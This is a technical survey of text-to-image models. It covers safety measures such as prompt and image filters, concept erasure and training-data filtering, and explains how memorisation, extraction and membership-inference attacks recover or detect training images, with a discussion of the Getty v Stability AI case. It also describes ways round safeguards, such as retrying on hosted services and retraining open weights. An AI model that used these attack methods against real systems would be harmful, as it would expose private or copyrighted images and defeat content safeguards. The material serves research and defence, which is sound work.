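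Published rates of sexual output from FLUX models vary widely. On the sexual prompts in I2P, Xue and colleagues flagged 16.5% of FLUX.1 Dev's pictures. *SafeGuider* (2025) reports a score of 64.6 for unprotected FLUX.1 on the sexual prompts and 6.4 with its safeguard. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports nudity in only 4.3% of pictures from FLUX Schnell, a faster version, across all I2P prompts. These studies measure different things, so a safeguard's effect is best judged by comparing results with and without it in the same study.

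Screening prompts and finished pictures has reduced harmful outputs more than most methods that steer the model. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 6,432 risky prompts, generating two pictures for each. Averaged across categories, 79% of prompts produced at least one risky picture, and four filters together cut this to 9%. A list of forbidden words alone cut it to 12%, but the researchers had written the list for the categories in their test.

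Their results also show that developers have concentrated on sexual content. PixArt generated explicit pornography for 21% of the relevant prompts, compared with 98% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it generated images of weapons and conflict for 93%. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest average, 92%, but that figure is inflated because the researchers kept only prompts that had already made Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX generate risky images.

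*InGuard* (2026), by Wang, Li and colleagues at Alibaba, is the most recent large test and covers five current open-weight models. Its 10,000 prompts were generated by software from real images. Some were harmless, and others asked for pornography, gore or one of five protected cartoon characters. Without safeguards, 44% to 57% of requests ended safely. Screening the prompt and the finished picture raised this to between 97% and 99%, but it blocked or changed 9% to 11% of harmless requests.

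InGuard places the checks inside the model. One classifier reads the text vectors, and another inspects an estimate of the finished code about halfway through denoising. InGuard matched or slightly beat the outside screening while affecting only 3% to 5% of harmless requests. It also edits the text vectors of risky prompts so that the model draws something acceptable, but this worked for only 30% to 68% of the pictures that would have been unsafe, so much of the protection has to come from blocking. The classifiers were trained on prompts made in the same way as the test prompts, and the researchers leave resistance to deliberate rewording for future work.

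### Suppressing a concept or removing it

Concept erasure changes a model's weights so that it no longer draws a chosen subject. It works fairly well on plain requests. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), Stable Diffusion reproduced the target concept 96% of the time before erasure and 15% to 27% of the time afterward, depending on the method.

A model that draws something else when prompted for an erased concept may still retain that concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that a model also draws a coherent picture when the prompt is a meaningless string of letters. They distinguish between erasure that steers the model away from a concept and erasure that makes the concept unlikely to appear in any picture. Researchers have repeatedly recovered concepts that erasure methods had suppressed.

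Erasing a concept more thoroughly tends to make the model worse at generating other subjects. In tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, a classifier recognised 70% to 75% of unrelated subjects after the four milder methods, but only 52% to 60% after the three more thorough ones. *EMMA* (2025) compares five methods and reports that they struggle to block the erased concept when a prompt refers to it indirectly, and that they also suppress things that only look like it. Some of the methods made the model's gender and ethnic biases worse.

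Newer methods may have eased this trade-off. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes CeFlune, which raised the erasure rate on Stable Diffusion 3 from 31% to 97%. The CLIP score, which measures how well images match the prompt, fell only from 25.4 to 24.8. A rival method erased slightly more but scored almost ten points lower than CeFlune on CLIP. Small CLIP differences can hide real damage, though. The mildest method that Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested and one of the most thorough differed by about two CLIP points, but by 22 percentage points in the share of subjects recognised.

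### Filtering the training data

Developers can also remove harmful images before training. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 filtered out sexual images but kept a text encoder that others had trained on unfiltered data. In the test with country names, this model still produced more nudity than version 1.4 with Safe Latent Diffusion. Combining the filtered model with Safe Latent Diffusion worked better than either alone.

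Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all harmful images from the training data, because their method can steer a model away from a subject only if the model has learned to recognise it. This reason applies when the developer controls how people use the model, but it is much weaker when people can run the model without the steering.

Filtering also has to account for a model's ability to combine subjects it learned separately. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, studied a proposal to remove pictures of children from training data so that a model can't combine them with adult sexual content. They trained models from scratch on filtered data and, for legal and ethical reasons, used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute.

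The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94% of the images of children, which would leave millions in a dataset of billions. After filtering, producing the substitute took only a few more attempts. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to models with open weights, because people can train those further. Even perfect filtering didn't prevent a model from learning the missing concept later. The filtered models were also worse at drawing playgrounds, women and mothers.

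An earlier group removed every picture of a person from the training data and afterwards couldn't get the model to draw people at all. Broad filtering can therefore work against direct requests, but few developers would accept a model that can't draw people.

Data filtering is now one of several safeguards. According to the model card for *FLUX.2 dev*, Black Forest Labs filtered its data for several kinds of unsuitable content and for known abuse material. Black Forest Labs (2026) also states that further training before release cut the FLUX.2 models' vulnerabilities by 77% to 98%, and that outside evaluators found less than a tenth as many serious vulnerabilities as in other leading open-weight models.

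In the Alibaba tests, a FLUX.2 model also did better than the other four models, drawing pornographic pictures for 30.5% of the relevant prompts, compared with 47% to 77% for the others. The gap is much smaller than the company's tenfold figure, but that figure concerns the most serious risks, such as abuse material and intimate images of real people, which the Alibaba tests did not cover.

### Hosted services and open weights

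Even if all four premises hold, the user needs a way to supply the input. Users of a hosted service can't set the initial noise, so they can't reach a harmful point in the latent space unless a prompt or picture leads to it.

They can still try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At r = 10%, a user needs seven attempts for a better than even chance of getting a harmful picture, and at r = 1% the user needs 69. A low failure rate per picture therefore protects a service much better if the service also limits or bans users who keep triggering its filters.

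A classifier can inspect the finished picture whether it came from unusual wording, unlucky noise or a backdoor's trigger. A harmful picture that gets past this check exploits a weakness in the classifier rather than in the latent space. The check also works only if the service keeps it switched on. Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica's own image generator produced pictures that Stable Diffusion's standard safety checker would have withheld.

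Someone with the model's weights rarely needs to exploit weaknesses in the latent space, because they can leave out the filters and undo built-in safeguards by further training. Creţu and colleagues propose that a defence for open weights should make such retraining take about as many resources as training a model from scratch, but the methods they tested fall far short of that.

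## What it means for a model to leak its training data

A trained model can reveal very different amounts about its training data. At one extreme, an attacker obtains a near-copy of a photograph they have never seen. At the other, the attacker already has the photograph and learns only whether the developer trained the model on it. People call both "leaking", but evidence that a model leaks in one of these ways is often weak evidence that it leaks in the other.

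Memorisation is a property of a model whose weights retain an individual training example closely enough to reproduce it. Extraction, reconstruction and membership inference are attacks, which the table lists from the most revealing to the least.

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The model, and perhaps a caption | A near-copy of a training image |
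| Reconstruction | The model and part of a training image | The rest of the image |
| Membership inference | The model and a complete image | Whether the image was in the training data |

An attacker who extracts an image also learns that it was in the training data, so extraction reveals more than membership inference does, but it succeeds less often. When Nasr and colleagues tested models trained on CIFAR-10, extraction worked for about 2.5% of the training images, while membership inference identified about 70%. A short list of extracted images therefore doesn't show that the others are private.

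Successful membership inference does not show that a model can reproduce an image. Training on an image may slightly lower the denoiser's error on it without leaving enough detail in the weights to reproduce it.

### Defining extraction and memorisation

By the formal definition given in the discussion of inversion, a training image x is extractable if an efficient algorithm A can recover a near-copy x̂ from the model without receiving x. The word "efficient" excludes hopeless methods such as generating every possible image until one matches. Nasr and colleagues call this (ℓ, δ)-extraction because the result depends on how the researcher measures the distance ℓ between two images and on the largest distance δ at which they still count as the same. Their usual distance is

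ℓ₂(a, b) = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²/d)

where d is the number of colour values in each image. If the values run from 0 to 1 and every one is off by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. Saving a picture as a JPEG file at quality 50 changes it by about 0.02 on average. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers set δ at 0.15. When they checked by eye, every picture within that limit was a near-copy, and so were a few beyond it.

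The definition requires only that some algorithm exists, so a successful attack proves that an image is extractable, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it isn't. Read literally, the definition would also allow A to be a program that already contains the picture, so it makes sense only if A has no source for the picture other than the model. In the experiments on Stable Diffusion, the attacker also had the captions, but a caption of a few words contains far too little information to specify a photograph this closely.

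A second definition accounts for the number of copies in the training data. An image x is (k, ℓ, δ)-eidetically memorised if it is extractable and at most k examples in the training set X lie within distance δ of it. ("Eidetic" means photographic, as in photographic memory.) The count includes x itself, so k is at least 1. Any extractable image meets this definition if k is large enough, so the claim is stronger when k is small. At k = 1, the model can reproduce a picture that appeared only once in its training data, whereas at k = 1,000 the picture may be a logo that anybody can find on the web, although its owner could still object to the copying.

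The number k is how many copies of a picture are in the dataset, not how many times training uses the picture. Training that makes hundreds of passes over a small dataset uses even a unique picture hundreds of times.

Counting copies takes a lot of computation. Nasr and colleagues had to compare each extracted image with every image in Stable Diffusion's training set, which they put at 160 million. The developers had also cropped every non-square picture to a random square, so the researchers had to try every possible alignment.

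### Pictures that are hard to classify

When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion draws a picture that anybody would recognise. The picture doesn't count as extracted, because the four closest training images are all more than 0.3 away, twice the limit. This is the right result if the purpose is to detect copies of particular photographs, since the model learned from many pictures of Obama and drew a new one. But Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the ability to draw a recognisable person can harm that person's privacy even when no photograph is copied. A private individual who finds their own face in a model's output is unlikely to be reassured that the picture differs from every training image.

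A distance limit can also flag images that the model hasn't copied. With CIFAR-10's small images, a strict limit of 0.05 mostly picked out skies and green landscapes, which resemble one another whether or not the model has copied anything. One new image of a sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, while a real copy of another image was 0.07 from its original, so any limit loose enough to catch the copy would also flag the sky. Other common similarity measures, including SSIM and CLIP, didn't solve the problem either.

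The researchers therefore compared the distance to the nearest training image with the distances to other training images close to the output:

ℓ(x̂, x) = ℓ₂(x̂, x) / (α · average of ℓ₂(x̂, y) over the n training images y closest to x̂)

With the paper's settings of α = 0.5 and n = 50, the score falls below 1 when the nearest image is less than half as far away as the 50 nearest images are on average. If that average is 0.065 for the sky, it scores 0.06/(0.5·0.065) = 1.85. If it is 0.2 for the copied picture, that picture scores 0.07/(0.5·0.2) = 0.7. Other reasonable settings changed the number of images that counted as extracted by up to 30%.

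This measure can miss copies of pictures that have many duplicates in the training data. If a training image has 60 identical copies, all 50 neighbours are equally close to the output, and the score is 2 no matter how closely the output matches the image. The measure also requires the training data, so a researcher can use it to verify an extraction, but an outside attacker usually can't.

A copied template with one changed part is harder still to classify, because the result depends on which distance the researcher uses. Suppose an output matches a training image exactly except in one of 16 equal tiles, where every colour value is off by 0.5. The ordinary distance is √(0.5²/16) = 0.125, which is within the limit of 0.15, so the picture counts as extracted. Nasr and colleagues also use a tiled distance, which is the largest distance between corresponding tiles. By that measure, the two pictures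 are 0.5 apart and clearly different.

The attack on Stable Diffusion generates many pictures from one caption and looks for groups that are nearly identical, since a model that keeps returning the same picture has probably memorised it. It uses the tiled distance to compare them because the ordinary distance produced too many false matches between pictures with the same grey background. But if the model fills in the changed part of a template differently each time, the tiled distance between those pictures is large and the attack may miss them, even though each would pass the final test for extraction.

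Templates also distort the count of copies. Suppose 200 training images share a layout and each pair differs as in the example above, at a distance of 0.125. Nasr and colleagues set the limit for counting duplicates at 0.1, so none of the 200 would count as a copy of another. Each would have k = 1, although 15/16 of the picture appears 200 times. With a limit of 0.15, k would be 200. A low k can therefore make a widely repeated layout look like a picture that the model memorised from a single copy.

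### Membership inference by loss and by likelihood ratio

Training lowers the denoiser's error on the training images, and the simplest membership inference attack exploits this. The attacker adds noise to an image x, runs the denoiser, and measures its squared error, the loss L(x). If L(x) is below a threshold τ, the attacker concludes that x was in the training data.

A loss threshold is a poor test of whether an image was in the training set because some images are easier to denoise than others. A model may have a lower error on a plain sky it has never seen than on a detailed street scene it was trained on. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Nasr and colleagues, the loss threshold had an AUC of 0.613. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a randomly chosen training image above a randomly chosen image from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5.

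The likelihood ratio attack, known as LiRA, corrects for this by asking what error would be normal for the particular picture:

1. The attacker trains several shadow models, which imitate the target model, each on a random part of the available data. Some of these parts include x and others don't.
2. The attacker measures the error on x under every shadow model and sorts the results into two groups, according to whether the model trained on x.
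3. The attacker fits a normal distribution to each group.
4. The attacker measures the target model's error on x and works out which distribution makes that value more likely.

Suppose the average error is 0.020 for shadow models that trained on the picture and 0.026 for the others, with a standard deviation of 0.002 in both groups. A target model with an error of 0.021 is half a standard deviation from the first average and two and a half from the second. That error is about 20 times as likely if the picture was in the training data as if it was not. An attacker who wants fewer false accusations can require a higher ratio before concluding that the picture was in the training data.

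A diffusion model's error on a picture depends on the timestep. Nasr and colleagues tested the attack across the full range of 1,000 timesteps, using 16 models that each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. Timesteps between 50 and 300 worked best. On Ho and colleagues' schedule, the added noise in this range has a standard deviation of about 0.17 to 0.78. Nasr's team suggests that denoising is easy for any picture when there is less noise and too hard for any picture when there is more.

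At timestep 100, the attack identified 71% of the training images while wrongly flagging 1% of images that weren't in the training data. Comparable attacks on image classifiers identify fewer than 20% of training images at the same false positive rate. This may be partly because developers often train diffusion models for much longer.

The error varies with the random noise, so the researchers averaged it over 20 draws of noise. They also averaged it over mirrored copies of each picture, because the models had trained on mirrored copies. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.1%, this averaging raised the share of training images identified from 7% to 44%.

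Developers can also use membership inference to audit a model. Nasr and colleagues generated images of random noise, called canaries, and added some of them to the training data. They measured how much lower the trained model's error was on the added canaries than on the ones they had left out. This method requires training only one model, and some canaries reached the highest possible score after just two insertions. However, they warn that a single training run may underestimate the leak in models that retain less.

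### Reconstructing half a picture

To test reconstruction, Nasr and colleagues hid the left half of a CIFAR-10 picture and had a diffusion model fill it in. They made 5,000 attempts for each picture, because each draw of noise gives a different result, and kept the ten best. To rank the attempts, they compared the target model's error on each completed picture, at timestep 100, with the error of a shadow model that had not trained on the original. An unusually low error under the target model suggested that the attempt matched something in its training data.

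A good reconstruction alone would prove little, since the missing half of a car can be roughly guessed without having seen the picture. The researchers therefore repeated the attack on 100 pictures, using models that had trained on them and models that had not. The reconstructions were substantially closer to the originals when the model had trained on the picture. In one example, the model trained on the picture restored something close to the missing half, while the other model filled in something quite different.

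Extraction worked much better when the attacker already had half of the picture than when they started from nothing. This attack also requires the model's weights and a second model trained on similar data. The clearest risk is therefore to pictures that people have partly hidden, such as a cropped photograph or a scan with an area blacked out.

### Attacks that use gradients

More recent attacks do far better, at least on small models. In *White-box Membership Inference Attacks against Diffusion Models*, Pang, Wang and colleagues replace the error with its gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would change the error. For one picture at one timestep, the gradient is

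∇L = 2(ε̂ − ε)ᵀ · ∇ε̂

where ε is the true noise and ε̂ the denoiser's prediction. The first factor is the denoiser's mistake, and the second shows how strongly each weight affects the prediction for this picture. Two pictures with the same error can have different gradients, so the gradient carries more information. Training has already adjusted the weights to fit the pictures in the training data, so those pictures tend to have smaller gradients.

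One of their test models has about 114 million weights, which is too many to compare one by one. The attack reduces them in four steps:

1. Measure the error at ten evenly spaced timesteps and take the average.
2. Compute the gradient of that average for all the weights in one pass.
3. Summarise the gradients in each layer of the network by a single number, their overall size.
4. Train a classifier on these numbers, using shadow models whose training data the attacker knows, and apply it to the target model.

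The table compares the results with two attacks that use only the error, under the same conditions on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Training images found at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 1.45% | 0.25% |
| Classifier trained on errors | 13.8% | 0.9% |
| Classifier trained on gradients | 99.7% | 82.9% |

The gap between the last two rows is good evidence that gradients reveal more than errors do, because nothing else about the attack changed. The likelihood ratio attack depends heavily on the number of shadow models and the length of training, which may explain why the first row looks inconsistent with the 71% that Nasr and colleagues report. Pang and colleagues point out that the earlier work found only 5% of training images after 200 passes over the data and 99% after 4,080.

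Training length also limits what the 99.7% can show, because the target model was trained for 400 passes over just 8,000 tiny images. The attack also worked on a text-to-image model that the paper calls Imagen, but this was an open-source imitation trained on 30,000 pictures, with about 250 million weights compared with 2 billion in Google's Imagen. None of the target models works on compressed codes, as large latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do, so the near-perfect scores are weak evidence about those models.

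The attack also needs shadow models that resemble the target. Its accuracy fell to roughly 70% or lower, compared with 50% for guessing, when the shadow models fitted their training data more or less closely than the target did. Somebody who downloads a model from Hugging Face may not know how long its developer trained it. Training shadow models for a large target is also prohibitively expensive. Nasr and colleagues estimate that even one would cost millions of dollars, and these attacks need several.

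A fair test on a released model is also hard to set up. Nasr and colleagues split one dataset at random, so the pictures inside and outside the training data did not differ systematically in any other way. An outsider can't do this with Stable Diffusion, because the developers have already chosen the training data. If the comparison pictures come from another website or a later year, an attack can score well based on differences in style or subject matter rather than anything the model retained. Fine-tuning a model on a small set of pictures allows a clean comparison, but the many passes over that set make membership much easier to detect.

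Even an attack that reliably detects 71% of training pictures with a 1% false positive rate may be too weak to support an accusation about a single picture. If an artist checks 10,000 pictures and 100 of them were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 71 and wrongly flag about 99. The evidence is stronger for a whole collection. If the attack flags 30 pictures out of 1,000 when only about 10 would be expected by chance, the developer very probably used some of them, although the artist still can't tell which.

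### Whether a model contains its training images

Evidence that a developer trained a model on a picture doesn't establish that the model contains it. Nasr and colleagues leave open whether this kind of memorisation means that models "contain" their training data, noting that technical and legal experts still disagree. The answer matters in copyright law, because selling or distributing an unauthorised copy of a picture can infringe copyright even if somebody else made the copy.

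The High Court in London came close to deciding this question in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, in which Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment on 4 November 2025. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of its pictures without permission. Getty dropped its claim about the training because there was no evidence that it had taken place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its claim about copied outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples.

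That left a narrower copyright claim, that the model itself was an "infringing copy" imported into the country. Under British law, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because producing its weights had involved copying Getty's pictures onto Stability's rented computers. It did not allege that the weights stored the pictures, and argued that they didn't have to.

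The judge agreed with Getty that an "article" need not be a physical object and can include an electronic copy held in cloud storage. But she agreed with Stability that an article must have contained a copy of a work at some point to be an infringing copy. In an earlier case, a memory chip counted as an infringing copy for the fraction of a second that it held one. By contrast, the judge found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held any of Getty's works, even briefly, and called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

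Professor Brox, an expert witness, calculated that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the first Stable Diffusion versions fit in 3.44 gigabytes, which makes the dataset about 64,000 times as large. The weights therefore can't hold all the training images, but they could hold a few. A hundred photographs, as ordinary compressed files of 50 kilobytes each, would take up about 5 megabytes, less than 0.2% of the size of the weights.

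The experts in Getty's High Court case agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to training images. Both sides also accepted a technical summary stating that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some for individual pictures. But the court had no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's works, and Getty didn't claim that it had. The judgment therefore doesn't settle whether weights that can reproduce a particular picture contain a copy of it.

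There is a good technical case that a diffusion model's weights contain copies of some training images, since a short caption and random noise can't supply the detail of a photograph that the model repeatedly reproduces. The objection is that the weights don't store the picture as a separate file, and nobody can point to the numbers that hold it. This matters less if the legal test is whether somebody can recover the work. British copyright law leaves room for that argument because it defines copying as reproducing a work "in any material form", including electronic storage.

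Getty partly won its separate trade mark claim, which concerned generated pictures that carried its watermarks. Such a picture is the reverse of the template example, because a small part is familiar from many training images and the rest can be new. It wouldn't usually count as extracted, since the whole picture isn't close to any training image, but the copied watermark was still enough for the court to find infringement in some cases.

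On 16 December 2025, the same judge let Getty appeal on the copyright claim in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025). She wrote that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy" and that no court had previously considered it for an AI model. She refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. The law firm Burges Salmon says a key question in the appeal is whether a model must store an actual copy of a work to be an infringing copy. The case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

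Getty argues that model weights can be an infringing copy without containing its pictures, so a victory on that point would not establish that they do contain them. It also wouldn't cover people who use Stable Diffusion through Stability's website, since Getty accepted that they never receive a copy of the model. If the High Court's interpretation stands, a rights holder who wants to treat downloaded weights as an infringing copy will probably have to show that the model memorised a particular work, and the most direct way to show this is to extract the work from the model.

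## The experiments that extracted training images

A model can output copies of its training images even when nobody is attacking it. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, found such copies in Stable Diffusion's output a month before Nasr and colleagues published an attack designed to extract them.

### Copies in ordinary samples

Somepalli and colleagues looked for partial copies as well as whole ones. They counted a generated image as a copy if it contained an object, in the foreground or background, that appeared identically in a training image, ignoring small differences such as those from cropping or mirroring.

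A single distance between whole pictures handles partial copies badly. Suppose a generated picture contains a car from one photograph and a tree from another, and is at a distance of 0.1 from each. By the triangle inequality, the two photographs can be at most 0.2 apart, yet they may have nothing in common. The researchers therefore also tried comparing pictures piece by piece and keeping the best match. To identify copies from Stable Diffusion, they used SSCD with a threshold of 0.5, as Wang and colleagues later did in their copyright attack.

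In their small models, copying depended heavily on the size of the training set. A model trained on 300 photographs of faces mostly produced near-copies of them. A model trained on 3,000 occasionally made blatant copies. With the full collection of 30,000, the closest matches were very similar to training images but not identical. The researchers also generated 100,000 pictures with a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet and found no significant copying.

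Stable Diffusion was trained on far more pictures than any of these models, but it still copied some of its training images. Somepalli and colleagues took 9,000 random captions from its training data and generated a picture from each. About 170 of the pictures (1.88%) had a similarity score above 0.5 with some training image, and many of these contained clear copies. None of the 9,000 matched the picture its caption came from. A stock phrase from listings for art prints produced the same sofa about 20% of the time, whatever artwork the rest of the prompt described.

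The 1.88% probably understates how often the model copies, because the researchers could search only 12 million pictures, less than 0.6% of the training data. Stable Diffusion also reproduced Munch's *The Scream*, which was in the training data but not in the part they searched. The figure is too high as a measure of extraction, however, because it includes pictures that share only a sofa or a background with a training image. Captions from the training data may also trigger copying more often than the prompts people normally write.

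### The attack on Stable Diffusion

Nasr and colleagues wanted to extract near-copies of whole images and recognise them without seeing the originals. Other researchers usually cite their paper, which appeared online in January 2023, as "Carlini et al., 2023", after its first author, Nicholas Carlini. Carlini's 2022 paper *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* is a separate work, which introduced the likelihood ratio attack. *Ethical Issues in AI-Enabled Disease Surveillance*, a 2022 paper by Borda, Molnar and colleagues, mentions adversarial attacks in only one general sentence and provides no evidence about diffusion models.

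The attack on Stable Diffusion v1.4 had four steps:

1. The researchers looked for training images with many near-duplicates, because models are far more likely to memorise these. Comparing 160 million images pixel by pixel would have taken too long, so they used CLIP to summarise each image in 512 numbers and compared those. They kept the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images.
2. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, each from different random noise. To save time they used a sampler that takes fewer, larger steps, which was about ten times as fast but gave worse pictures.
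3. For each caption, they compared the 500 pictures with one another and linked every pair that was nearly identical by the tiled distance.
4. They looked for a clique, a group in which every picture is linked to every other. If a caption produced a clique of at least ten, they predicted that the model had memorised an image.

A single matching pair is weak evidence, since 500 pictures form 124,750 pairs and a few may match by chance. A clique of ten requires all 45 pairs within it to match. The researchers chose ten by hand to keep false alarms acceptably rare.

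The test needs ten copies among 500 generated pictures, so it can find an image that the model reproduces in about 2% of attempts. It would usually miss an image reproduced 1% of the time, because 500 attempts would give only about five copies. An attacker could generate more pictures per caption, so the results are a lower limit on what this method can extract.

The researchers generated 175 million pictures, ranked the cliques by how similar their members were, and compared them with the original training images. They found 94 images within the distance limit of 0.15, and another 13 near-copies when they checked the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by eye. That makes 107, but the January preprint, which reports the same two figures, gives the total as 109.

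An attacker without the original images has to rely on the ranking. With a strict cut-off, the researchers could identify 50 memorised images with no false positives. A cut-off loose enough to include all the memorised images would also let in false positives, but more than half of the flagged images would still be real copies.

Most of the extracted images (58%) were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject. Another 17% were products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters. About 35% carried an explicit notice restricting their use, and a further 61% had no such notice but may have been covered by the general copyright terms of the websites they came from. All of them were already on the public web, so the privacy harm in this case was small, but a model trained on private images such as medical scans would presumably leak those too.

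The 94 images came from 350,000 captions, or about one caption in 3,700. The researchers chose duplicated images, so this rate can't be applied to the training data as a whole. Most of the extracted images had at least 100 copies in the training set, and the experiment provides little evidence about images with only a few copies.

### What the captions gave away

The attack required the captions and knowledge of which images had many duplicates. Anyone could get both for Stable Diffusion, whose training data came from a public list. An outsider attacking a hospital's private model would have neither, although Nasr and colleagues point out that medical image captions may follow an easily guessed format. An attacker may not need the exact caption. In the paper's opening example, a public figure's name was enough to reproduce her Wikipedia portrait at a distance of 0.031, although the original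 caption was longer.

Knowing the caption makes the attack less realistic, but a caption is far too short to specify a photograph. *Data Reconstruction* (2024) expresses this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A program that sends the model one caption is extremely short compared with the complexity of the image that comes back. Roughly, a 50-character caption takes 400 bits to store and picking one of 500 generated pictures takes another 9, while a compressed 50-kilobyte photograph takes 400,000 bits.

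### Copies after a single step

Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, repeated the experiment independently and found a similar number of exact copies with much less computation. When he ran Stable Diffusion for only one denoising step, most captions gave a blur, but captions of memorised images often gave a recognisable copy. This fits the earlier explanation that a denoiser's first predictions are normally blurry because they are averages, since a denoiser that has memorised one picture for a caption has little to average.

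Webster turned this into a score for each caption c:

score(c) = ‖σ·ε − D(σ·ε, c)‖²

where σ·ε is the initial noise at full strength and D is the model's estimate of the clean result after one step. The score is high when a single step changes the noise a great deal, which suggests that the model is already confident about the final picture. Scoring 2 million captions took 2 million runs of the denoiser. Generating 175 million pictures takes 2.8 billion runs even at 16 steps per picture, about 1,400 times as many.

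Webster also tried a score for attackers who can't see the noise. To compute it, an attacker generates four images from different noise, each in a single step, and checks whether the same edges appear in the same places. This score was less precise, partly because plain textures and backgrounds caused errors. Users of a hosted service can compute it only if the service lets them choose the number of steps, as Midjourney did.

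Webster then tested other models with captions that had worked on Stable Diffusion v1. The table separates exact copies from copies of a template, in which the same part of the picture varies each time, such as the colour of the carpet in a shop's photograph. The last column counts copies of a training image other than the one the caption belonged to.

| Model | Exact copies | Template copies | Copies of another caption's image |
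|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1 | 71 | 45 | 37 |
| RealisticVision | 90 | 32 | 15 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 29 | 14 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | 4 | 21 | 0 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

RealisticVision and OpenJourney are versions of Stable Diffusion v1 that other developers fine-tuned. Both still reproduced images from the original training data, so a developer who builds on somebody else's model can inherit its memorised pictures. The much lower numbers of exact copies from Stable Diffusion v2 and DeepFloyd probably reflect their developers' removal of duplicates before training. (Webster's text reports no exact copies from Stable Diffusion v2, but his table lists four.)

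The Midjourney result matters because it shows that a hosted service can leak training images even when the company keeps its weights and training data private. Webster found 15 copies by entering about 100 prompts by hand and varying the number of steps until a copy appeared, so the result doesn't give a rate for normal use. He started from captions known to work on another model, so his test would have missed images that only Midjourney had memorised.

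### Imagen and images without duplicates

Nasr and colleagues also attacked Imagen, a model that Google had not released. It has 2 billion weights, compared with 890 million in Stable Diffusion. They took the captions of its 1,000 most duplicated training images, again generated 500 pictures from each, and extracted 23 training images. They published no examples because some of Imagen's training data were private.

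"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" concludes that Imagen memorises far more than Stable Diffusion, since extraction succeeded for 2.3% of the captions tested on Imagen, about 86 times the rate for Stable Diffusion (94 in 350,000). But the two rates aren't comparable, because Imagen was tested on the 1,000 most duplicated images in its dataset and Stable Diffusion on the top 350,000. The top 1,000 images in a dataset have more copies on average than the top 350,000, so we would expect a higher rate even from the same model.

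Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide a fairer comparison in *MGE*. They ran the same kind of attack on Stable Diffusion v1.5 with only the 500 most duplicated captions, and extracted 7 images using an ordinary sampler that adds fresh noise at each step.

| Model | Captions | Images extracted | Share of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 | 0.03% |
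| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | 500 most duplicated | 7 | 1.4% |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 10,000 greatest outliers | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 500 greatest outliers | 3 | 0.6% |

The 86-fold gap almost disappears when the numbers of captions are similar. Seven successes in 500 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.6% to 2.9%, which includes Imagen's 2.3%. The datasets also differ in how often their most common images occur, so the remaining gap is weak evidence that one model memorises duplicated images more readily than the other.

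The last two rows come from a search for memorised images that appeared only once in the training data. Nasr and colleagues expected unusual images to be the most vulnerable to extraction. They measured how far each training image lay from its 1,000 nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space, then prompted Imagen with the captions of the 500 most isolated images. Imagen reproduced three of them. None of the three had a duplicate in the training data, so they count as memorised at k = 1 under the formal definition, and removing duplicates would not have protected them.

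Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most isolated training images. At Imagen's success rate, it would have reproduced about 60. However, many of the 10,000 are less unusual than the top 500, and in the top 500 alone the same rate would give only three. The result still suggests that Stable Diffusion memorises less, but Imagen's three successes are too few to say by how much. Nasr and colleagues suggest that Imagen memorised more because it is larger and was trained for longer on a smaller dataset. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

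### Small models trained on CIFAR-10

Nasr and colleagues found many more copies in small models they trained themselves. They used the 16 models from the discussion of membership inference, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. These models generate pictures without a prompt, so the researchers generated 65,536 pictures from each, just over a million in total, and compared every one with the training data.

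The researchers identified copies by the calibrated distance described earlier, which is low when a picture is much closer to one training image than to its 50 nearest training images on average. They found copies of 1,280 different training images, about 2.5% of CIFAR-10, counting duplicates in the training set as one image. They describe the test as a way to verify that the models memorise, not as a realistic attack, because it requires the whole training set. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) makes the same point and adds that the total depended on several models trained on different parts of the data.

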